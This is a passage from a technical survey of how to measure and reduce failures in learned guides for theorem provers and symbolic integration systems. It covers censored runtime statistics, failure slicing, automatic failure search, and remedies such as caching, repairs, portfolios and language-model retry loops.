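| 10 s | C stopped | 4 | 0.67 |
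| 20 s | D solved | 3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 40 s | E solved | 2 | 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.22 |
| 60 s | F stopped | 1 | 0.22 |

The four solved runs took 16.8 seconds on average. Counting C as 10 seconds and F as 60 raises the average to 22.8 seconds, which is still too low because both runs would have taken longer.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to programs for logical satisfiability, uses a stopped run for as long as it lasted and then leaves it out. Whenever runs finish, the estimate shrinks by the factor

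1 − d/n

where d is the number of runs that finish at that moment and n is the number still going just before. In effect, it assumes that C would have continued like D, E and F. This gives an estimated 78% solved within 60 seconds. Counting C as a failure would give 67%, and dropping it 80%.

That assumption fails if runs were stopped for reasons related to their difficulty. If someone gave the shorter limit to problems that looked hopeless, C was probably harder than the others and 78% is too optimistic. The estimate also can't extend past the data, as *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) points out. The table doesn't show whether F needed one more second or would never have finished.

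A guided search that runs out of states to try has to stay in the count as unsolved, rather than being treated as censored. If C had ended this way after 10 seconds, the estimated share of problems solved within 60 seconds would be 67%.

Many comparisons summarise the results with a *penalised average*. PAR-2 counts each unsolved run as twice the time limit, as del Río and England did for variable orders, and PAR-10 counts it as ten times the limit. Both require the same limit for every run. With a limit of 60 seconds for the six runs, PAR-2 is 51.2 seconds if C would also have timed out, but 33.2 seconds if C would have finished after 12 seconds.

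*SATzilla* (2011), which describes a program that picks a solver for each problem, treats the time of a stopped run as a lower bound. It first fits a model of the run times, uses the model to estimate how long the stopped runs would have taken, and fits the model again with those estimates. The six runs allow a simple version of this. If the times are exponentially distributed with mean m, a run that has already lasted 10 seconds will take another m seconds on average. Starting from 22.8, each round replaces m with

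(2 + 5 + 20 + 40 + (10 + m) + (60 + m)) / 6

which gives 30.4, then 33.0, and finally settles at 34.25 seconds. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the true average could be far higher. *Run2Survive* (2020) also draws on statistics for censored data, but estimates a whole distribution of run times for each algorithm and problem instead of a single average.

### Two systems that change places

A plot of the number of problems solved against time avoids penalties altogether. Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 problems on the same machine, and P is quick but soon stops improving, while Q starts slowly:

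| Time limit | P solves | Q solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 55 | 10 |
| 10 s | 68 | 50 |
| 60 s | 72 | 78 |
| 300 s | 74 | 88 |

P solves 18 more problems than Q with a limit of 10 seconds, but Q solves 14 more than P with a limit of 300 seconds. A user who waits at a keyboard would therefore choose P, while someone who leaves proofs running overnight would choose Q.

Penalised averages can reverse the order too. With the 60-second limit, if P's solved problems took 3 seconds on average and Q's took 14, PAR-2 is 35.8 seconds for P and 37.3 for Q, so P looks better although it solved six fewer problems. Under PAR-10, Q looks better, with 143 seconds against P's 170. Publishing the whole curve is safer because the ranking here depends on the penalty.

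If P and Q run under different time limits, their scores come from different points on their curves. With 10 seconds for P and 60 for Q, Q would win by 78 to 68, even though P is ahead when both have 10 seconds. A faster machine has the same effect as a longer limit, because a processor twice as fast can do as much work in 10 seconds as the old one did in 20.

Unequal time limits do not undermine a ranking if the lower-ranked system had more time. AlphaIntegrator solved a larger share of problems than SymPy with a limit of 10 seconds per problem, against SymPy's 120. If the hardware was comparable, equal limits could only have widened AlphaIntegrator's lead.

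Published results for theorem provers often differ in much more than time. Xu lists several for the miniF2F problems, including 10.4% for Sledgehammer in Isabelle, 32.4% for Lean's grind, and 38.9% for the automatic verifier of Dafny, a programming language. These systems use different languages and libraries. Even the tie between Xu's search and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL is hard to interpret, because one attempt by a symbolic search may take more or less computation than 32 proofs from a language model. Xu presents the figures only as reference points. Xu also describes a fairer test of eight versions of the search under the same limits on time and work, but gives no results from it.

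### One grade for every failure

Running systems under equal limits doesn't by itself show how each failed run ended. *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests* (Abbasi, 2025) collects comparisons of computer algebra systems from December 2018 onwards. The April 2020 edition tested seven systems on 71,994 integrals and graded a result F if the system returned the integral unevaluated, ran out of time or crashed. SymPy got an F on 67.6% of the problems, but this doesn't show how many of them it could have solved with more time.

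When an integral has no closed form, returning it unevaluated is the right result. A system that did this got an A, while one that ran out of time got an F. A slow system could therefore fail a problem that it would have passed by stopping sooner and returning the integral unevaluated.

A later edition separates the three outcomes. For one set of problems, with a limit of three minutes, the failures were:

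| System | Returned unevaluated | Timed out | Exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 50 | 124 | 29 | 203 |
| Giac | 115 | 11 | 2 | 128 |
| Maple | 121 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| FriCAS | 96 | 8 | 0 | 104 |

SymPy has the most failures, 203, but returned the fewest integrals unevaluated. With more time, its total could fall to 79, lower than any other system's in the table, or stay the same, depending on how many of its timeouts would have succeeded. More time would not change Maple's total of 121. Some exceptions may not be mathematical failures, because the test program reached some of the systems through another program, SageMath, and that connection can break.

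Rubi's *Integration Test Results* separately counts timeouts after 120 seconds, integrals that a system returned unsolved, and invalid antiderivatives. The last category matters because users can spot a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

Proof search requires finer distinctions. Xu's program records, among other outcomes, steps of the wrong type, steps that time out, steps that produce too many new goals, and steps that may have been good but were never run because the budget had run out.

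Timeouts can also be counted as successes, as they are in most of the figures from Welleck and colleagues. They counted timeouts during checking as failures only in their 50-answer test on sums of validation problems, because timeouts were unusually common there. The failure rate for sums of two problems fell from 14.5% with ten answers to 6.8% with 50. The true improvement was probably larger, since only the 50-answer figure counts timeouts as failures.

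### Finding the weak groups

A developer can find where a system fails by dividing the test problems into groups, or *slices*, and comparing solve rates. In the April 2020 tests, SymPy solved 71.8% of the problems from independent test sets but only 13.6% of the trigonometric ones, which make up almost a third of the collection. Maple solved more problems than FriCAS overall (83.5% against 68.1%), but FriCAS did better on exponentials (87.7% against 80.2%).

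For a guided search, the most useful slices follow the possible causes of failure:

- **By rule.** Group the problems by a rule in their recorded solution, such as substitution. A low rate for one rule suggests that the guide underrates it or that the engine is slow to apply it.
- **By solution length.** Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* store the number of steps that Rubi needs for each of more than 72,000 integrals. Since 2023 Abbasi's series has reported results by this number, according to its *email release notes summer 2023* (2023).
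- **By library.** Compare theorems from libraries in the training data with theorems from unseen ones, as the seL4 experiments did.
- **By frequency in training.** Count how often each step of the recorded solution occurs in the training data, and sort the problems by their rarest step. A solve rate that falls steadily as the steps get rarer points to rare-case neglect. Problems with a count of zero have a support gap.

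All four group labels depend on a recorded solution or on knowing where a problem came from. The system might have solved the problem another way, so a label describes one solution, not the problem. For instance, Rubi may take many steps to solve an integral that another system solves in one.

Slices also overlap, which can make a harmless difference look like a cause. In this invented example, problems that need a rare rule tend to have long solutions:

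| | Short solutions | Long solutions | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 675 of 750 (90%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 80% |
| Rare rule | 90 of 100 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60% |

Among problems of similar length, the rare rule makes no difference to the success rate, although problems that involve it have a success rate 20 percentage points lower overall. Adding more examples of the rule to the training data would probably not help.

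Comparing many groups of problems creates false alarms. If 20 independent groups were all equally difficult, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one differed significantly from the rest at the usual 5% level. A developer who finds a weak group this way should confirm the weakness on new problems before trying to explain it.

### Theorems whose proofs use the axiom of choice

*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) groups theorems in a less obvious way, by whether their proofs depend on the axiom of choice. In Lean, this axiom allows a proof to take an element from any non-empty type without specifying which one. Much ordinary reasoning relies on it, including the principle that every statement is either true or false. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, directly or through other theorems, so a program can sort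 all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, into the two groups.

Mendoza-Smith took 251 theorems from Mathlib, removed their proofs and gave Lean's aesop tactic 60 seconds for each. In a second test, a learned model called ReProver proposed eight possible first steps, and aesop tried to finish the proof after each of them. The success rates were:

| Library proof | Theorems | aesop alone | ReProver and aesop | Steps meant for another theorem |
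|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use choice | 50 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Uses choice | 201 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Although aesop alone solved only ten theorems in the first group and three in the second, the difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The Wilson intervals for the two rates, 11% to 33% and 0.5% to 4.3%, don't overlap.

The last column is a control to check whether any extra first step would help. The extra step in the control did not help, so ReProver's gains came from steps that suited the particular theorem. These gains were modest. With ReProver, the ratio between the groups fell from about 13 to about 5, but the difference fell only from 18.5 percentage points to 17.5.

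Another control used theorems that depend closely on one of Lean's other two basic axioms but not on choice. On 60 theorems for each, aesop solved 11.7% and 13.3%. Neither rate differs significantly from 20%, and both are well above 1.5%. Dependence on an axiom in general therefore doesn't explain the gap. (Among the 47 theorems closest to the axiom of choice, aesop solved none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.6%. The rule of three gives 6.4%, because it uses a one-sided limit.)

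Neglect of rare cases doesn't obviously explain the difference either. The theorems that use the axiom of choice are the harder group, but they are also the more common one, making up 74% of the 42,355 theorems whose recorded tactic proofs were long enough for Mendoza-Smith's other analyses. And aesop works from a fixed set of rules, so it has no training data in which some cases could be rare.

Those rules may be the real cause. Putting Lean's command for classical reasoning before aesop changed none of the 251 results. It also didn't help with eight simple test statements that need such reasoning, although another standard tactic proves them. Aesop could prove one of the eight, the principle that a statement is either true or false, once Mendoza-Smith supplied the relevant theorem by name. Mendoza-Smith therefore leaves open whether theorems of this kind are inherently hard or aesop merely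 lacks suitable rules.

Proof length is another possible explanation. Proofs that use choice tend to be longer, and length alone predicted aesop's failures fairly well. Mendoza-Smith compared proofs of similar length, from the same file, by the same author and on similar topics, but only to study how the proofs are written. The success rates have no such control, and aesop's 13 total successes are too few to divide further.

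A developer also can't tell whether a new theorem belongs to this slice, because the label comes from a finished proof, and another proof of the same theorem might avoid the axiom.

### Searching for failures automatically

Slicing requires a guess about what matters, such as length, library or an axiom. In 2021 Welleck and colleagues developed a program called SAGGA that needs less guidance. It is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly makes random changes to integrals and keeps the ones that Lample and Charton's model gets wrong.

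By default, SAGGA starts with the expressions 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1. It produces variants by replacing part of an expression with x or a random whole number, changing an operation, or adding a term. The model writes an antiderivative for each variant, and SymPy checks it. A variant scores 0 if the model's first answer is right. Otherwise it scores 1 divided by its length, so shorter failures, which are easier to understand, score higher.

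SAGGA saves the failures with high scores. To choose starting points for the next round, it sorts the candidates into ten clusters of similar expressions and takes the best from each. If it took only the highest-scoring candidates, it might spend every round on variations of the same mistake.

In most settings, SAGGA found 1,000 failures within three or four rounds of about four minutes each on one graphics processor. However, the model's near-perfect scores on its own test sets were measured with ten answers allowed per problem, whereas SAGGA normally counts only the first.

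The model failed on some problems that are nearly identical to ones it solved. It integrated 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22, and 13 cos 18x but not 13 cos 19x. It handled 30ˣ but failed on 119ˣ, one of many failures with x in an exponent. For one fraction with high powers in the denominator, the model never stopped generating output.

A variant of the score favours failures close to problems the model can solve. In one case, the solvable integral contained tan x and the failure SAGGA found nearby contained tan(2x²) instead. The second integral has no elementary antiderivative, so the model could not have answered it correctly. The count of 1,000 therefore includes impossible problems as well as mistakes. One could avoid this by applying the random changes to the antiderivative and differentiating the result, as Lample and Charton did for part of their training data.

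The same approach could test a guided search, but it would take longer. With AlphaIntegrator's limit of ten seconds per problem, testing 4,000 variants could take up to 11 hours, and each failure would still need diagnosing.

The number of failures that SAGGA finds does not measure how often the model fails in practice, because each round starts from the failures of the last. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to test the model on a random sample of problems of the same kind and find out how common such problems are in use. In Welleck and colleagues' coefficient tests, the model's first answer was wrong for 28% of simple cosines. If such cosines made up 1% of the integrals that people enter, they would add 0.28 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

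## What reduces these failures and what it costs

Most remedies for failed searches use some of the time, memory or training effort that the search was already short of, so whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how much of these it uses as well as how much it helps.

### Predicting whether a method will work

Maple, a commercial computer algebra system, has 13 integration methods and tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. A method may run for a long time before it fails, so some have a *guard*, a short hand-written test that decides whether to start the method. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (2024), Barket, Shafiq and colleagues trained a small transformer for each method to make the same decision.

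The guard for Trager's method, which handles integrands that contain roots, never rejects an integral that the method could solve. But it passed 19,287 of the test integrals, and the method solved only 15.9% of them, or about 3,060. When the transformer screened the same integrals, its predictions were right for 95.4% of them, and the method could solve 93.4% of those the transformer passed. These figures imply that the transformer would have prevented all but about 170 of the 16,200 failed calls, but also about 700 calls that would have succeeded.

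Barket and colleagues consider wrongly skipping a method the less serious error, because another method may solve the integral. Maple could also move rejected methods to the end of the queue instead of dropping them, so a wrongly rejected method would still be tried if time allowed.

The transformer needs about 0.09 seconds per integral, whereas the guards need about a millionth of a second. Barket and colleagues call the transformer's time inconsequential, but that depends on how long the failed calls take. A prediction saves time on average only if

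c < f × T

where c is the time it takes, f is the share of calls that it rightly prevents and T is the average length of a failed call. For Trager's method, f is about 0.83 after the guard has done its work, so a failed call has to last more than 0.11 seconds. The Risch method succeeds on 89% of the integrals, so even a perfect prediction could prevent only 11% of the calls. Its failed calls would have to last more than 0.84 seconds. Barket and colleagues did not measure how much time the whole integrator would save.

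One of their findings could lead to a much faster check. The transformer for the Risch method gave low ratings to integrals that contain an absolute value, which is not among the elementary functions the Risch algorithm is designed for. A hand-written test for absolute values would take almost no time.

Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, choose a method in two stages. The first drops the methods that will probably fail, and the second ranks the rest. They ranked methods by the simplicity of the answer, but the same design could rank them by speed. On 50,000 integrals, ranking alone took 93,845 attempts to find an answer to each, while the two stages together took 57,411, or 39% fewer. The paper gives the reduction as 63.5%, but that is how many more attempts ranking alone took. Since every integral needs at least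 one attempt, the number of wasted attempts fell by 83%, from 43,845 to 7,411. But the system chose the best method for 87.8% of the integrals instead of 89.6%, because the first stage sometimes dropped it.

These integrals came from the same generators as the training data. Maple's own test suite contains 13,040 suitable integrals from unit tests, user queries and bug reports. On those, the best model chose the best method only 73% of the time, though it still did better than Maple's fixed order. When it was wrong, it tended to choose Maple's general-purpose method, which was among the methods that succeeded most often in the training data. Of the integrals it got wrong, 57% had symbolic coefficients, like the a in ax², and the training data had none. A model that predicts which steps will fail can thus have the same gaps as the guide it is meant to help.

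### Doing repeated work once

Keeping a checked proof state in memory made Shen and Shi's Lean tests 14 times faster without changing any result, so caching is usually the first thing to try. A search can save more time if it detects when two different paths lead to the same state.

ViaLean, Xu's Lean prover without a learned model, treats two states as equal if they have the same goal and the same assumptions in the same order, regardless of variable names. When the search reaches a known state, it reuses the recorded steps, proofs and failures. This comparison is a quick lookup, but it misses equivalent states that are written differently. The seL4 system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* turns both states into theorems and uses Isabelle to check whether each follows directly from the other. This catches more duplicates but takes two calls to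 Isabelle for each pair of states.

Reusing a failure is safe only if the step would fail again, so it is useful that ViaLean records timeouts separately.

The rule from the section on slow steps, which is to try first the step with the highest ratio of success probability to running time, would also help, but it requires an estimate of each step's running time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* lists cost-aware search as future work. Restarts, which greatly helped Gomes and colleagues, suit searches whose length depends on luck.

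### Reserving places for unlikely steps

A state in a Lean proof may allow 40 rewriting steps and only one proof by contradiction. If they are all ranked together, rewriting steps can fill the whole list of candidates. ViaLean prevents this by choosing from each kind of step in turn. The list then includes every available kind, as long as it has at least as many places as there are kinds. By default, it holds up to 32 steps, with at most four of each kind.

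This protects each kind of step but can still remove a useful individual step. If the useful step ranks tenth among the 40 rewritings, a limit of four removes it, although a single ranking with 32 places would have kept it.

A search can also reserve places by giving every candidate a minimum probability. Suppose a search has nine candidates at each state, one of each kind, and divides 10% of the probability equally among them. In the earlier example of Levin tree search, the solution has eight steps, seven rated 0.5 and one rated 0.001. The low rating rises to 0.012 and the others fall to 0.461, which cuts the bound nearly sevenfold, from 1,024,000 expansions to about 150,000. If the guide had rated all eight steps at 0.5, the same change would have nearly doubled the bound, from 2,048 to about 3,900.

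Xu credits ViaLean's 122 solved miniF2F problems to the whole system. Besides reserving places, ViaLean merges equal states, looks a few steps ahead and calls Lean's standard tactics to finish goals, so we don't know how much the reserved places contributed. Burton's fixed tactic openings are better evidence for the general idea because Burton changed little else, and the openings helped a model that rarely varied its first step.

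### Repairing rejected steps

An invalid proposal may still contain a useful idea, so the seL4 system tries to repair it. When the tactic is wrong, it keeps the facts and tries them with 12 common tactics. When a fact doesn't exist, it searches 128 relevant facts for the three with the most similar spelling. This can correct a small spelling mistake in a name, but not a name the guide has made up entirely.

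In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation*, repairs proved 19 of the 77 theorems that had no valid proposal. They also proved 26 (11.8%) of a broader set of 220 theorems, for which fewer than 5% of the proposals were valid. If the 77 theorems are among the 220, repairs proved only seven of the other 143. Repair apparently helps much less when the guide proposes even a few valid steps.

Trying new versions of failed steps means executing more steps. At the error rates from the failed searches, a batch of 128 proposals contains about 54 that cite a nonexistent fact and 16 that use an unsuitable tactic. Three new versions of each proposal with a nonexistent fact and 12 of each with an unsuitable tactic would add about 350 steps, although some would be duplicates. This is clearly worthwhile when a state has no valid proposal, because the search would otherwise stop there, but the time may be better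 used elsewhere if the state already has 40 valid steps.

### Adding missing examples

The simplest remedy for rare cases is to give them more weight in training. In the earlier example, 999 integrals need integration by parts and one needs a substitution. If the rare integral counts 999 times as much as each of the others, learning to tell the two kinds apart lowers the loss nearly 90 times as much as it did before.

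Reweighting can also do harm. If the guide still can't distinguish the two kinds of integral, it now rates both steps at 0.5. The rating of integration by parts falls from 0.999 to 0.5 for the common integrals, so a solution with eight such choices has a Levin bound of 2,048 expansions instead of 8. The guide may also simply memorise the one rare example.

Symmetric copies avoid that danger because they are new examples with known labels. Renaming the variables, for instance, restored the accuracy of the models that choose variable orders. The number of renamed versions grows quickly with the number of variables, so for larger problems one would train on a random selection. The method works only where such a symmetry exists, and it can't add types of problem that are missing from the collection.

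Filling a gap in the training data requires a teacher to solve new problems. The largest known gap in the data for Maple is integrals with symbolic coefficients, and Barket and colleagues suggest generating some. To label each integral, they have to run all the integration methods on it. They describe this as extremely time-consuming for their million training examples, although they only have to do it once.

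### Learning from failed searches

Expert iteration discards every search that doesn't find a solution, which can be nearly all of them when the guide is new and the problems are hard. Yet a failed search still contains many valid steps, and the steps leading to each state it reached solve the easier problem of reaching that state.

Tuero and colleagues train a guide for puzzles on failed searches as well as solved problems. When a search fails, their program groups the states it visited into clusters of closely connected states. It then picks two states from neighbouring clusters and treats the path between them as a training example, with the second state as a *subgoal*. One network learns to propose subgoals and another learns which moves lead to them. The system can learn which subgoals to prefer only from solved problems.

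They tested the method with a relative of Levin tree search that also uses a learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Each system had 16 hours to learn to solve 10,000 hard training problems of each type:

| Puzzle | Solved with an ordinary guide | Solved with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| CraftWorld (collecting materials and making tools) | 54 | 9,985 |
| BoulderDash (collecting diamonds and opening the exit) | 19 | 10,000 |
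| Travelling salesman (visiting every city on a grid) | 0 | 10,000 |

On 100 new problems of each type, the system with subgoals solved all of them and the ordinary one none.

The ordinary guide had no subgoals and also learned nothing from failed searches, so this comparison changed two things at once. Tuero and colleagues separated the two only for BoulderDash, where they trained the new system on successful searches alone. This was already much more efficient than ordinary training, and adding the failed searches improved it further. The distance estimate also mattered. Levin tree search, which used the same kind of subgoals but no distance estimate, solved only nine of the CraftWorld problems and 31 of the BoulderDash problems.

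Running several networks slows each expansion. Total times and expansion counts imply that the system with subgoals took about two to four times as long per state, including training. It still took less time overall because it expanded far fewer states.

The exception was Sokoban, where the ordinary guide learned faster at first and the other system caught up only towards the end. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the clusters don't correspond to anything useful in Sokoban. If so, a developer who wants to apply the method to proofs or integrals would first have to check whether the clusters of states make sensible subgoals there.

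### Searching for tasks that the guide fails

A developer can look for failures during training. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems such as deliveries, block stacking and Sokoban. One language model writes a set of rules for each type of problem, and a second, the adversary, looks for problems on which the rules fail. The adversary has access to the program that generates the problems and can vary settings such as the number of boxes. When it finds a failure, the first model receives the details and revises the rules.

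The rules act as a guide. Most of them must be right every time, so the search never needs to reconsider them. Where that requirement is too strict, a rule can mark several objects to try in turn, and the search backtracks if the first one fails. In Sokoban, for example, the rules might leave open which box to push next.

With these rules, the search solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, most of them within a second, and solved more than any of three established planners did. The adversary's contribution is harder to judge. For 35 of the 43 types of problem, four proposals from the adversary led to no change in the first set of rules. Each of these types cost between $1 and about $4 in model fees and took at most 3.2 hours. Six types needed six to 20 versions of the rules, cost $29 to $73 and took five to 11 hours. The adversary can therefore have improved the rules for at most eight types,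 but those include Sokoban and other problems on which a first attempt is least likely to be right.

The adversary also leaves a gap in the training data. Drexler and colleagues keep a problem for training only if an ordinary planner can solve it, because a problem that the rules fail on might have no solution. Problems that neither the rules nor the planner can solve therefore never reach the training set. SymPy left the same kind of gap in AlphaIntegrator's data.

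Finding failures is also not the same as removing their cause. KataGo remained vulnerable to new ring attacks after training on many old ones.

### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof can create training data for a single problem. According to Google DeepMind's paper in *Nature* (November 2025), a language model writes millions of variants of a hard problem. AlphaProof tries to prove them, learns from its successes and tries the original again.

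The variants help with problems that the prover almost never solves, where expert iteration gets stuck. If the prover succeeds in 5% of its attempts on some of the variants, 4,000 such attempts produce about 200 proofs. These proofs may teach it steps that the original problem also needs, and it may then be able to solve harder variants.

Training on variants of the problem takes the most computation of the remedies here. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof ran for several days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. That may be acceptable for a few important problems, but not for thousands of routine integrals. The method can also fail, as it did on the two combinatorics problems. We can't tell from the contest result how many of AlphaProof's three solutions depended on the variants.

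### Adding a second solver

A *portfolio* is a set of solvers that attempt the same problem. If one solver solves a share a of the problems, another solves b, and both solve a share s, together they solve

a + b − s

A second solver therefore adds most when it succeeds where the first one fails, even if it is much weaker overall.

Wu's method, for example, translates an olympiad geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows, so it doesn't need the auxiliary points that AlphaGeometry's model has to add. In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues tried it on the 30 problems used to test the original AlphaGeometry. Wu's method solved only 15, compared with AlphaGeometry's 25, but these included two of the five that AlphaGeometry had missed, so together they solved 27. A second solver with 15 successes could have added anywhere from zero to five problems,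 and if the two systems' failures had been independent, the expected total would have been 27.5. Wu's method also needed little computing power, since it ran on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem.

A fallback can also finish a proof that the first system has begun, as Sledgehammer does in the seL4 system. To prove a lemma that a certain relation between access rights is symmetric, the guide split the problem into cases and Sledgehammer proved the remaining cases. In a test on 200 theorems with DeepSeek V3.2 as the guide, adding Sledgehammer raised the success rate from 33% to 52%.

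The calls to the 16 best states can add 16 minutes to every failed search if they run one after another. The seL4 searches are already long. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* gives a two-hour limit for all methods but reports that 19% of its successful proofs took longer. If only proofs within the limit counted, the system's best success rate would fall from 77.6% to about 63%, still far above the 40% that Sledgehammer achieves alone.

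Running the second solver first can save time. Of the two invented systems in the previous section, P solves 55 of 100 problems within a second, and Q solves 78 within a minute. If P runs for the first second and Q for the other 59, a user gets 55 answers within a second and loses hardly any of Q's. Similarly, one early call to Sledgehammer might spare the seL4 system many long searches, if most of Sledgehammer's successes come quickly.

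A language model can take over when a symbolic program fails. *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a computer algebra system to solve hard integrals. The model proposes an answer, and the system checks it numerically and then symbolically. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again. In one example, the model's first answer for ∫ x⁷ cos(x⁴) dx is ¼ x⁴ sin(x⁴), and its second adds the missing term ¼ cos(x⁴).

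If that fails too, the model proposes a substitution or another way of writing the integral, and both try again once the computer algebra system has confirmed that the two versions are equal. Neither could integrate x³ log³(x + 2) log(x + 3) directly. The model then suggested replacing x³ with

(x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8

which is the same polynomial in powers of x + 2. With this version, the model found the integral. The useful step here was an expansion around an unusual point, which a fixed list of rules might well not include.

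Belyy and colleagues estimate these model fees per 100 integrals:

| Model | One direct answer | Answer, retry and transformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $56.30 | $169.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $15.90 | $52.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $1.74 | $10.79 |
| Llama Maverick | $0.02 | $0.09 |

The total for GPT-5.5 Pro appears to count the first stage twice. Calculated the same way as the totals for Gemini and DeepSeek, it is about $113. The extra stages multiply the cost by two to six, so a developer with a fixed budget should compare them with asking a better model once. The full procedure with DeepSeek V4 costs less than a single answer from Gemini.

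### Whether larger models make this unnecessary

One might object that most of these remedies compensate for small guides with narrow training data. A large general model has been trained on far more mathematics and code, so fewer steps are rare in its training data. It can also plan several steps ahead. On this view, developers should wait for better models instead of correcting the steps that weak ones propose.

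The planning results give the objection some support. General language models wrote all the rules that Drexler and colleagues tested, and usually got them right on the first try. Drexler and colleagues also cite recent work in which frontier models rival the best planners on tasks from a planning competition. For hard integrals, Belyy and colleagues found that the strongest models do well without any help, and that transformations help weaker models more. That remedy seems to become less valuable as models improve, but retries and transformations still added correct answers even for the strongest models.

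The best evidence against the objection comes from seL4, where *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* gave a large general model one kind of help after another on the same 200 theorems:

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With relevant facts and similar steps in the prompt as well | 33.0% |
| With Sledgehammer as well | 52.0% |
| Small model trained on seL4, with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

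The remedies raised the large model's success rate more than ninefold, and a far smaller model with the right training data still did better.

This comparison reflects knowledge of one project more than model size. The small model had learned from 26,081 seL4 theorems, while the large one saw only a few relevant examples at a time. A large model with the same training might have beaten both. DeepSeek V3.2 is also no longer the company's latest model. The paper tried two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on one theorem about swapping access rights. Both recognised the setting but misused seL4's special tactics and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help. One theorem is too few to draw conclusions from, but the same type of error dominated the small model's failed searches.

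Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on where the necessary knowledge comes from. A larger model is likely to have learned more standard calculus and olympiad tricks, but the lemma names in a private or newly written library still have to be in its prompt or training data. A larger model also doesn't make the symbolic engine faster, though it may be better at avoiding the slow steps.

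Tree search with DeepSeek or GPT-4o cost about $4.10 per theorem, which was too expensive to run on the full set. The seL4 search requests 128 proposals at every state, and a small model can produce these much more cheaply. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* suggests having a frontier model break a long proof into parts and small models search for the individual steps. Drexler and colleagues go further and use language models only during training, so the search that later solves the problems runs without them.
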